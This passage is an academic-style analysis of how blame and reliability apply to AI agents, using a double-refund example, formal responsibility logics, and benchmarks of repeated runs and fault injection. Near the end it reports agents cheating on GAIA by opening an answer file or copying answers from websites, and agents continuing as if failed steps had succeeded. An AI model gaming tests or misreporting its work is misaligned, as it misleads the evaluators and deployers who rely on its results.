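Because the measure uses observations, it can understate an agent's effect on the world. Suppose an agent can pay a refund through a tool that always works, but can see the result only in a ledger that omits one completed refund in ten. The agent's choice fully determines whether the money moves, but the measure gives only about 0.76 bits when applied to the ledger. It would give a full bit if applied to the seller's balance, which is what matters to the seller.

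### Separating moral luck from legal luck

Broersen uses his logic to explain why the law treats equally careless people differently. In his version of the drunk-driver case, two men take the same risk by driving home after ten beers. The police stop one, who pays a 300-euro fine. The other kills somebody, and a court convicts him of involuntary manslaughter.

Broersen represents rules by marking some futures as violations. Under a moral rule against taking a risk of at least k, every future that follows from such a choice is a violation, even if nothing bad happens. Under a legal rule, only the futures in which the harm occurs are violations. Suppose the rules forbid taking a risk of 1% or more of paying a customer twice, and the agent knows the true rates and makes a new choice of procedure for each refund.

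| Rule | Violations in 10,000 refunds, blind retrying | Violations in 10,000 refunds, checking the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, with a 1% risk limit | 10,000 | 0 |
| Legal, with a 1% risk limit | 400 | 0 |
| Legal, with the risk limit set at 0 | 400 | 40 |

A limit of 0 is a simple form of strict liability, because every choice meets the limit and so any double payment is a violation, no matter how careful the agent was.

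Broersen then shortens his legal rule and wrongly says that the short version is equivalent to the long one. The short version applies only when the agent's choice makes the harm certain. In his model, the driver believes he has a 10% chance of hitting someone, so even the fatal journey wouldn't break the short version. The long version gives the verdict Broersen wants.

He concludes that moral luck in the outcomes of actions doesn't exist, and that people believe in it because they confuse morality with law. His model doesn't prove this, because he defines a moral violation as following from the choice alone, so the outcome can't make a difference. Someone who thinks the driver who kills is morally worse could write an equally consistent rule that depends on the outcome.

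Broersen's explanation of the legal difference is more useful, though he concedes that he could arguably have reached it without the logic. A bad result is some evidence of carelessness, for a court as for anyone else. Lawmakers also have to consider what a light sentence for a death would signal to other drivers. Broersen admits that this involves some "scapegoat justice".

### Calculating a degree of blame

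A rule with a risk limit only says whether somebody broke it. In work with Max Kleiman-Weiner, Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gives a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. It depends on how much likelier an action made the harm than some alternative would have, and on how much more the alternative would have cost:

blameworthiness relative to an alternative = (chance of harm from the action − chance of harm from the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

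If the alternative isn't safer, the first bracket counts as 0. If it isn't more expensive, the extra cost counts as 0. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The overall degree of blame is the highest figure for any alternative. (A later passage in the paper prints the two costs in the wrong order, but the definition itself is clear.)

Blind retrying has a 0.04 chance of paying twice, and checking the ledger has a 0.004 chance, a difference of 0.036. If checking costs 2 units more than blind retrying and N is 10, the agent's blameworthiness for a double payment, relative to checking, is 0.036 × 8/10 = 0.0288. It would be about 0.035 with N at 100, and 0.0072 with N at 2.5, which is allowed if nothing costs more than 2. The definition doesn't specify which N is right, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the allowance for cost "somewhat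 subjective".

They include cost because of cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom lived, but we don't usually blame him.

The overall degree of blame is higher than 0.0288, because the agent could also have done nothing after a timeout. That would have reduced the chance of a double payment to 0 at no extra effort, so the overall degree is at least 0.04. This seems wrong, since doing nothing leaves 100 customers without their money. A modeller can fix it by counting the unpaid customers as a cost of doing nothing. If that cost is more than 2.8 units above the cost of blind retrying, the figure for doing nothing falls below 0.0288. Idempotency keys would also have prevented every double payment, so by the same calculation they raise the agent's blameworthiness above 0.0288 if using one would have cost less than 2.8 extra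 units.

Like Broersen's moral rule, this measure doesn't depend on what happens. The blind agent gets the same score whether its refund goes well or costs a seller money. The measure does depend on which harm we ask about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a person who can pull a lever to reduce one victim's chance of dying from 1 to 0.2, while five others will die in any case. If he doesn't pull it, he is blameworthy to degree 0.8 for the first victim's death, ignoring cost, and not at all for the other five.

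Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge some agents by the probabilities they should have had, rather than the ones they believed. For example, a drunk driver may think he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor who never read the warnings may think a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition. An engineer who never measured the timeouts can therefore score the same as one who knew about them. But the model doesn't specify how much the engineer should have known, which is what Zimmerman and his opponents disagree about.

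Praise works differently from blame, since Bob doesn't earn praise for Tom's survival just because he could have shot Tom and didn't. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore judge praise by comparing the action with a default, usually doing nothing or doing what people expect, and they require that the agent intended the good result. A marketplace that checks its ledger might earn praise if most of its competitors retry without checking, but not if everyone checks.

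Their account of intention also avoids the odd conclusion that an agent that retries blindly is attempting to pay twice. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would have had no reason to act as it did if the action hadn't affected that result. The refund agent would have no reason to retry if customers would get their money anyway, but it would still have a reason if retrying had no effect on double payments. So it intends to pay the customer but doesn't intend to pay twice.

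This works only if the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value for it. Under this definition, an action isn't intended if another available action would have had a higher expected value for the agent. GPT-5.6 Luna picked a useless idempotency key over a valid one, so the definition implies that it either preferred the useless key or didn't intend to pick it. The model can't represent an agent that acts intentionally but chooses badly.

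### When no single party could have prevented the harm

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives strange results for groups. They describe fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. If each fisherman has good reason to expect the others to overfish, his restraint would probably have changed nothing, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. But the group could easily have saved the fish, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest dividing the group's blame among its members but leave the method to further research.

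Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study two problems with responsibility in groups. They call someone responsible for a bad outcome if she could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap if nobody meets this condition, and diffusion if more than one party does.

Responsibility is diffused, for example, when two factories pollute a river and the fish die only because both did. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov illustrate a responsibility gap with a dance team that must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their colours separately and arrive in red, white and blue, and none of them could have guaranteed a match.

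If the dancers choose in turn and see the earlier choices, the gap closes. If Ann goes first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann goes last, she alone is responsible. But choosing in turn doesn't always close the gap. In many US states, a death row prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have saved him alone, whoever decided first. If two parties acting at the same time could each have prevented a harm, having them act in turn never removes the diffusion of responsibility.

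Idempotency keys fit the clemency pattern because they protect an order only if the marketplace sends them and the payment service accepts them. If neither company does its part, neither could have guaranteed the protection alone. The resulting responsibility gap doesn't require a machine, let alone one that learns. This only partly supports Tigard and Königs's view that AI creates no distinctive gap, because Jiang and Naumov's gap concerns only the power to prevent an outcome, while Matthias's argument also depends on foresight.

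It can be hard to find out whether a procedure allows gaps or diffusion. To rule out a gap, one must show that for every combination of actions that ends badly, somebody had an alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome whatever the later responses. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for a complexity class called Π₃. Ruling out diffusion is complete for Π₂, which is probably easier. Unexpectedly, ruling out both together is also complete for Π₂. Unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong, no efficient method works for every procedure. This matters for large systems with compact rules, but two companies can write out all the combinations.

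### Responsibility for the gap itself

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call someone second-order responsible when nobody is responsible for an outcome and that person could have prevented this gap. If a conference paper goes unreviewed, the reviewer assigned to it is responsible. If nobody was assigned, the person who should have assigned a reviewer is second-order responsible.

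Suppose the payment service decides first whether to accept keys, and it refuses. Accepting them would have given the marketplace the power to protect every order, and the marketplace would have been responsible for any later failure. By refusing, the service made sure that neither company would be responsible in the ordinary sense, which makes the service second-order responsible.

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties act once each, in a known sequence, and some combination of actions would have avoided the harm, then somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than n. They prefer finding a responsible individual this way to blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, because blaming a group diffuses responsibility again.

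The model contains no chance, so a tool that sometimes fails has to count as one of the parties. It also assumes that each party knows what the earlier ones did, which a lost reply prevents. When the agent checks the ledger, 40 double payments remain. In the model, the payment tool acts first and moves the money, the ledger then omits the payment, and the agent acts last with full knowledge of both. The agent could have prevented the second refund by not resending, so under the model it is responsible every time. But the real agent can't tell these 40 cases from the 100 in which the customer is still waiting.

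Streit, in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, shows more generally why definitions based on guarantees fail when outcomes depend on chance. In one case, Alice and Bob must each load a gun with a blank or a bullet and shoot at an innocent person. One bullet may kill, and two certainly will. Both choose bullets and the victim dies. Neither could have guaranteed the victim's survival, even with the other's choice held fixed, yet both seem responsible. Streit proposes that someone is responsible for an outcome if she had an available action that would have made it less likely.

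Streit's definition separates the refund agents well if the bad outcome is that a customer doesn't get exactly one refund. Without keys, no procedure can rule this out, so none of the agents is ever responsible under a definition that requires a guarantee. Under Streit's, the agent that retries blindly is responsible when it fails, because checking would have made the failure less likely. The agent that does nothing is also responsible, but the one that checks isn't, because it had no better option.

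Streit gives two versions of the definition. The first compares the chances before anyone knows what the other agents will do, and the second takes their actual choices as given. If we treat the tool as another agent and take its lost reply as given, the careful agent becomes responsible again, since not resending would have prevented the double payment. Streit says that the choice between versions depends on background assumptions, such as whether the agent knows what the others will do. The refund agent doesn't know, so the first version suits it better.

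### The "Accountability Horizon" theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that if AI agents become autonomous enough, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility to individuals remains. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among the people and AI agents involved:

- only those who causally affected the outcome get a share;
- nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome;
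- at least one share is large enough to matter;
- the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to systems that contain a loop in which people and AI agents influence one another. Its measure of autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the AI agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest such product in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop with m members, the shares then add up to at most m(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/m.

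For a loop of three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so a tenth is left over. The last step is simple arithmetic and is correct, so the theorem's importance depends on whether its conditions and assumptions are reasonable.

The cap on shares is the least plausible condition. Suppose an employee issues refunds by hand and knows that her method pays twice in 4% of cases. She can foresee a particular double payment with a probability of only 0.04, so the cap limits her share of the responsibility for it to 4%. It would take 25 people like her to reach full responsibility, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. The same problem arises for any unlikely harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give low scores to low risks, but they don't require the scores to add up to 1.

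The employee's case also conflicts with Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. Their proof assumes that the probabilities with which the parties could foresee the outcome add up to at least 1, which is often false for rare harms.

Another problem with the proof's step from autonomy to foresight is that it treats having little information about an outcome as giving that outcome a low probability. An AI agent's choice may be impossible to predict even when the result is easy to predict. If nine of the agent's ten possible actions would cause the same harm and it picks one at random, everyone can foresee the harm with a probability of 0.9.

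Few current deployments seem likely to reach the threshold. A refund agent that hands doubtful cases to an employee and acts on her answers forms a loop of two, which has a threshold of 0.5. The agent would exceed it only if, more than half the time, it did something she would not approve. Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples don't cross their thresholds either. With their illustrative figures, a hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both against a threshold of 0.667. A third system, which drafts policy for officials to review, has no loop. The trading system crosses its threshold only when they raise its autonomy.

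They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems. They calculated the unassigned share with the formula from the proof, so the results had to agree with the theorem. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

The theorem also leaves out people outside the loop, because it concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect. A developer who writes the retry rule, or a manager who deploys the agent without keys, is not a member but still affects what happens there. These people often have the best opportunity to prevent the harm.

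Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to the group as a whole. It also disappears if more than one party can be fully responsible for the same harm, as Baum and colleagues hold about answerability, because the shares then don't have to add up to 1. The theorem does establish the narrower point that a system of fixed shares can't both cap each share at what the person could foresee and always assign all of the responsibility.

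### What the modeller has to decide

Even under a sound definition, an agent's blameworthiness can vary greatly with how someone describes the harm. When the blind agent handles 10,000 refunds, its blameworthiness for a double payment on one particular order is 0.036, relative to checking and leaving cost aside. For the outcome that at least one customer gets paid twice, it is practically 0, because the careful agent would almost certainly have paid somebody twice as well. For the outcome that more than 100 customers get paid twice, it is practically 1, since the blind agent can expect 400 such payments and the careful agent 40. All three figures are correct, so a marketplace that wanted to look blameless could choose the second description without misapplying the definition.

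The list of available actions matters just as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Davidson's climber, whose nerves make him let go of the rope. They say he didn't let go intentionally because, at that moment, he had no alternative. The verdict is right, but they reach it only because they already know he had lost control. If we listed holding on as an option, nothing in the model would show that his nerves had removed it. The model therefore doesn't solve the problem of deviant causation.

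Anyone applying these formal models to an AI agent similarly has to decide whether consulting the ledger was an option if the agent could have asked for it but its developers never trained it to do so. If it was, the agent's choice was worse than an available alternative; otherwise, the comparison applies to the developers, who could have trained the agent differently. Most of these formal models also assume that the AI agent has beliefs, preferences or real choices. Someone who agrees with Hattiangadi that language models have no beliefs can accept every theorem but deny that the agent's part of the calculation describes anything. They can still use the same formulas for the marketplace, whose managers plainly had beliefs and options.

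## What repeated runs of the same task show

Researchers can measure how often an AI agent succeeds without settling whether it has beliefs or makes choices. They give it a task, restore the software and data to their starting state, and run the task again. Many published scores come from only one run per task, which can't show whether an agent would pass every time or got lucky.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

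Two scores summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The first became common in tests of code-writing models, where a program can run all the attempts and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the second in 2024 with τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

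pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark reports the average of these figures over its tasks.

The marketplace agent that retries blindly settles 96% of orders correctly, so its chance of settling 20 in a row (pass^20) is 0.96^20, or about 0.44. For the agent that checks the ledger, the chance is 0.996^20, or about 0.92. Both agents score almost 1 on pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. But the marketplace can't pay a refund 20 times and keep the attempt that went well, so pass^k is the more suitable measure for refunds and other actions that take effect at once. pass@k is suitable when someone can check the work and discard failed attempts.

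An agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, so a perfect record over 20 runs doesn't firmly rule out a failure rate of about one in seven.

### Failures that cluster by task

Li and colleagues built ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 business tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. They ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. Each run of a task starts from the same database and opening request. At the end, a program compares the final database with the one correct version. The agent can take any steps to reach that version, but it fails if it leaves out a change, alters the wrong record or adds anything extra.

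| Model | Average success | Passes all 20 runs, if every task had equal odds | Passes all 20 runs, measured | Two runs of the same task disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 0.03% | 47.53% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | Less than 0.01% | 46.89% | 7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | Less than 0.01% | 17.60% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | Less than 0.01% | 10.93% | 27% |

The drop from the first column to the measured pass^20 is steep, but far smaller than it would be if each model were equally likely to pass every task. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing each run of every task, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. It nearly always succeeds on about half of the tasks and succeeds about 36% of the time on the rest.

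The last column is an estimate based on the benchmark's standard errors, which reflect how much success rates vary from task to task. If Opus 5 were equally likely to succeed at every task, two of its runs on the same task would disagree 45% of the time instead of 8%. GPT-5.4 succeeds almost as often as Opus 5, at 65.36%, but two of its runs on the same task disagree about 19% of the time, compared with 8% for Opus 5.

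Qwen3.8-27B is at the other extreme, passing at least one of 20 runs on 89.35% of tasks and all 20 on 10.93%. On about 78% of tasks, then, it passes some runs and fails others. Someone who saw only its best run on each task would think it could do nearly everything in the benchmark.

When an agent's failures cluster in particular tasks, they are easier to foresee, which matters for responsibility. A company that ran each of its own tasks 20 times on Opus 5 could find many of the tasks the model fails and give them to staff. It would have a poor excuse for letting the agent handle a task that had failed all 20 times. A company that did the same with Qwen3.8-27B would mostly learn that any task might fail. It could foresee many failures but not which runs would fail, so it would have to check almost everything or use a different model.

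Training can reduce the variation. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with the benchmark's pass-or-fail verdicts as rewards, its average score rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. By the same estimate, disagreement between runs fell from 27% to 20%.

### Why the same task can end differently

ThinkingBox-Bench starts every run from the same database, but another language model plays the customer and words its replies differently from run to run. An agent may therefore fail on one run because the customer's answer was less clear, so some of the inconsistency in its score comes from its environment.

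The desktop tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point to unclear instructions and cosmetic changes to the screen as two more causes outside the model. Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 more than the cosmetic changes hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed, but it suggests that a user or deployer can sometimes improve reliability without changing the model.

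Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by the clearest sign of trouble in each. In about 80% of them, on average across models, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet condition, and sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. For Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the shares were 96% and 97%. In another 10% of failed runs, also averaged across models, the agent made a change that the software accepted but that was wrong for the task. Li and colleagues warn that these labels describe what is visible in the record and don't establish a cause.

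Nobody deliberately broke the tools in this benchmark, so many of the errors were probably correct rejections of bad requests. If a booking system rejects a change because the agent chose an unavailable room, the agent caused the error. The marketplace's lost replies, by contrast, would occur however well the agent behaved.

The benchmark is also easier than real work in some ways. The simulated customer always cooperates and never changes their mind or misremembers a detail. For 477 of the 507 tasks, grading checks only the final database, so an agent that made the right change and then told the customer something false would still pass.

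### Four parts of reliability

pass^k combines how often an agent succeeds with how evenly its successes are spread across tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to measure reliability separately from success. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries treat reliability, and took four dimensions from them. Twelve metrics put these into numbers:

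| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay steady |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
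| | Environment | How much survives a change in data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | How much survives when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks the agent is 80% sure of succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is surer of its successes than of its failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between its confidence and the result |
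| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they occur |

The overall score averages the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used the 165 validation questions, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, they used 26 airline tasks and left out the other 24, in which other researchers had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with faults in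 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the records for broken rules.

Setting the temperature to zero was meant to leave only the differences between runs that come from causes such as rounding errors and server load. This worked only partly, because reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, GAIA agents browse a web that changes, and τ-bench has a simulated customer whose replies can vary. As in ThinkingBox-Bench, the scores measure the whole setup and can't isolate the model's contribution.

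### Checking the consistency formula

The formula for outcome consistency changed between the preprint and the final paper, and the two versions measure different things. Princeton's *Methodology*, a page by the same research group, gives the earlier one. For a task with success rate p̂ over K runs, the score was

1 − s² ÷ (p̂(1 − p̂))

where s² is the sample variance of the results, and any negative score counted as 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevented division by zero.)

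With pass or fail results, the squared deviations from the average add up to K × p̂(1 − p̂), and the sample variance divides this sum by K − 1. So whenever the runs disagree, the fraction in the formula equals K ÷ (K − 1), whatever the success rate. For five runs this is 1.25, so the score is −0.25 and counts as 0. If all the runs agree, the variance is 0 and the score is 1. The old formula thus reduced to the share of tasks on which all runs agree. It gave the same score to an agent that passed four times out of five and one that passed three.

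Several readers noticed the mistake. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which carries the latest results, the corrected score for each task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

Over five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent passes all or none, 0.36 if it passes four or one, and 0.04 if it passes three or two. The measure therefore differs from the share of tasks with all passes or all failures, because tasks with mixed results also add to it.

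The new formula inflates scores when there are few runs. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because by chance it sometimes passes or fails nearly every run. Over 20 runs, its expected score is 0.05. Outcome consistency scores from five runs are therefore not directly comparable with scores from 20.

Neither version gives an agent a higher score for succeeding. A refund agent that paid every customer twice would fail every time and still have perfect outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The agent with the highest overall reliability succeeds 74.6% of the time and scores only slightly higher, at 0.83.

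### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over two years but reliability improved only slightly. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced.

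The two scales make this comparison difficult. Some of the robustness scores were already close to 1 for weak models, so they couldn't rise much. Outcome consistency can fall as an agent improves. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1, and if it learns to pass each task half the time, its score drops towards 0. Part of the slow progress therefore comes from how the index works. The finding that capable agents often fail tasks they have already solved doesn't depend on the index, and ThinkingBox-Bench supports it independently.

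Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models can solve a task in more ways. Most agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in a different order. This makes them harder to audit, but it isn't necessarily a fault. An agent may do equally well whether it checks the ledger before or after writing to the customer.

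Reliability also depended on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

Agents' confidence has become better calibrated, especially in Claude models, so newer agents judge their overall success rate more accurately. They are much worse at identifying which individual tasks they failed. Guessing would produce a discrimination score of 0.5, and the agents on the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence gave no useful information about which tasks had gone wrong. Such an agent can't be relied on to send its own mistakes to an employee, so the deployer needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a daily comparison of orders and payments.

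Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

### Injected faults and reworded instructions

The agents seemed to handle broken tools well. Eight of the 15 agents on the tracker have a fault robustness score of 1.00, and the lowest score is 0.81. Prompt robustness varies more, from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures but have trouble with reworded requests.

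The details of the fault test make the first result much less impressive. The researchers describe a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools, which triggers a fault in 20% of calls. According to their outline of the code, the wrapper then tries to recover up to three times before it tells the agent anything, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three attempts fail:

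0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the experiment followed this outline, the agents encountered faults in about 2% of calls. In a task with ten calls, an agent would have about a 19% chance of encountering at least one.

The simulated faults are also easy to handle. In the outline, a call that ends in a fault never reaches the real tool, so a timeout always means that nothing happened and retrying is always safe. In the marketplace, four out of five timeouts come after the money has moved. The agent that retries blindly would do very well in this test and still pay 4% of customers twice. The high scores show that agents can cope with occasional error messages, but not that they can tell whether a request that timed out took effect.

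The rewording test also has a weakness, although it probably matters less. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, and was instructed to keep all the information. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. Other rewordings may have made a task harder by accident. Some of the measured sensitivity to wording could therefore come from changes to the task itself.

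The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA by opening a file that contained the answers, and some agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. Separately, a missing software component made the agent fail every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet. Both problems would have made an agent look more consistent regardless of its skill, since copied answers are right every time and tasks that need the missing component fail every time. The final results come from a repaired setup.

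### Longer tasks and a constant rate of failure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as that time increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work.

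METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for such curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

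0.5^(t ÷ T50)

where T50 is its 50% horizon. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives a length of 0.32 × T50, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. For a 99% chance of success, a task would have to be about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

METR's figures don't fit this ratio well. In its first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer earlier that year, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes and a ratio of 0.25. The Opus 4.5 result can't refute the model on its own, because the 95% interval for its 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours.

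Clustering is a possible explanation. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for the agent and half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on the hard tasks and 10 hours on the easy ones. Within each group, the agent fails at a constant rate, as Ord proposes. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. A low ratio can therefore mean that tasks differ in ways their length doesn't capture, even if Ord is right about each kind of task.

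This also affects how a deployer should read the 80% horizon. It may mean that the model passes each task of that length in four runs out of five, or that it always passes four tasks in five and always fails the fifth. In the first case, someone has to check every result. In the second, it may be enough to find out which tasks not to give the model.

### What the scores say about control

Shepherd measures control as the share of circumstances in which behaviour matches a plan closely enough. A benchmark's average success rate has the same form. Its tasks and runs are the circumstances, and its pass mark sets how close the match must be. The success rates for separate tasks correspond to the bars of his histogram, which he trusts more than any single average. An average can hide differences between tasks. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost equal averages, but Opus 5 does better on the consulting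 firm's tasks (66% to 55%) and GPT-5.4 does better on hotel bookings (68% to 50%). Shepherd would accept that there may be no answer about which has more control overall.

On this view, repeating a task exactly is a weak test of control. Frankie, who hit a home run with his eyes shut, would do it every time if the pitch and his swing never varied. Likewise, a model on a perfectly predictable computer would pass an identical task always or never, and we could not tell from that consistency what would happen if a customer phrased the request differently. Rewording the instructions or changing a date format is more like throwing the ball one mile per hour faster. The robustness scores are therefore better evidence of control than outcome consistency, provided the changes resemble those the agent will meet in use.

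There is no agreement on what those changes are. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a given time under given operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because agents may encounter almost any website, tool or instruction, and there is no fixed distribution of tasks to test them on. Shepherd faces the same difficulty when he asks which variations are normal. A company can do better than a general benchmark by testing the agent on a representative sample of its own past orders.

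The benchmarks guard well against counting successes that almost any action would have produced, as when Mike avoided throwing a double six. Li and colleagues checked that an agent that does nothing would fail each task in ThinkingBox-Bench, so success requires the right change to the right record. An agent that succeeds in 20 runs out of 20 almost certainly isn't just lucky.

Scores from repeated runs are less informative about how the agent succeeded. On Shepherd's account, the result has to come about through the agent's plan, by a route that normally works. A program that checks only the final database can't distinguish an agent that worked out the answer from one that copied it. The corrections that matter to Frankfurt's account are also hard to see in these scores. An agent that changes its route when something goes wrong gets a lower score for keeping its actions in a consistent order,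 even if the change let it complete the task.

A benchmark's pass mark may not match what people care about. An agent fails ThinkingBox-Bench whether it refunds the wrong customer or gives the right refund but leaves the support ticket open. Shepherd's darts player had much more control over hitting a wide target than over hitting the bullseye, and an agent could similarly have good control over avoiding serious harm but poor control over getting every detail right. Rabanser and colleagues measure severity separately for this reason, but they rely on another language model to judge it.

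Finally, these tests score the agent without the people around it. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. A marketplace with a mediocre refund agent, idempotency keys and a daily check of its accounts may control double payments better than one with a better agent and neither safeguard.

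## What happens when tools are made to fail

Most benchmark runs use tools that work, so we learn little from them about what an agent does when a tool fails. If a refund agent never encounters a timeout, it gets the same score whether it would have responded to one by checking the ledger or by paying the refund twice. Researchers test this by making tools fail on purpose, a method known as fault injection.

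### Comparing disturbed and undisturbed runs

The experiments change only whether a tool fails, keeping the task, data and model the same. Engineers have long tested computers this way, and reinforcement learning researchers had already randomised some of an agent's actions for a similar purpose.

If a fault occurs in a share f of tasks, and the agent succeeds in a share s of undisturbed tasks and a share r of disturbed ones, then

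overall success = (1 − f) × s + f × r

Suppose two agents both complete 95% of fault-free tasks, but one completes 90% of tasks that contain a fault and the other completes 10%. If 2% of tasks contain a fault, their overall scores are 94.9% and 93.3%, a difference that could easily go undetected in a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. If every task contains a fault, their scores are 90% and 10%.

Measuring the effect of tool failures requires an agent's scores both with and without them. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks involving real files and databases, and made a chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. It also ran the tasks without planned failures, but reports only the results with them. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in 19% of its runs with a planned failure, but it is a small model and might have failed many of the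 tasks anyway. In 118 of the four models' 2,100 runs with a planned failure, the agent never made the call that was set to fail, so no failure occurred.

### Errors with and without a message

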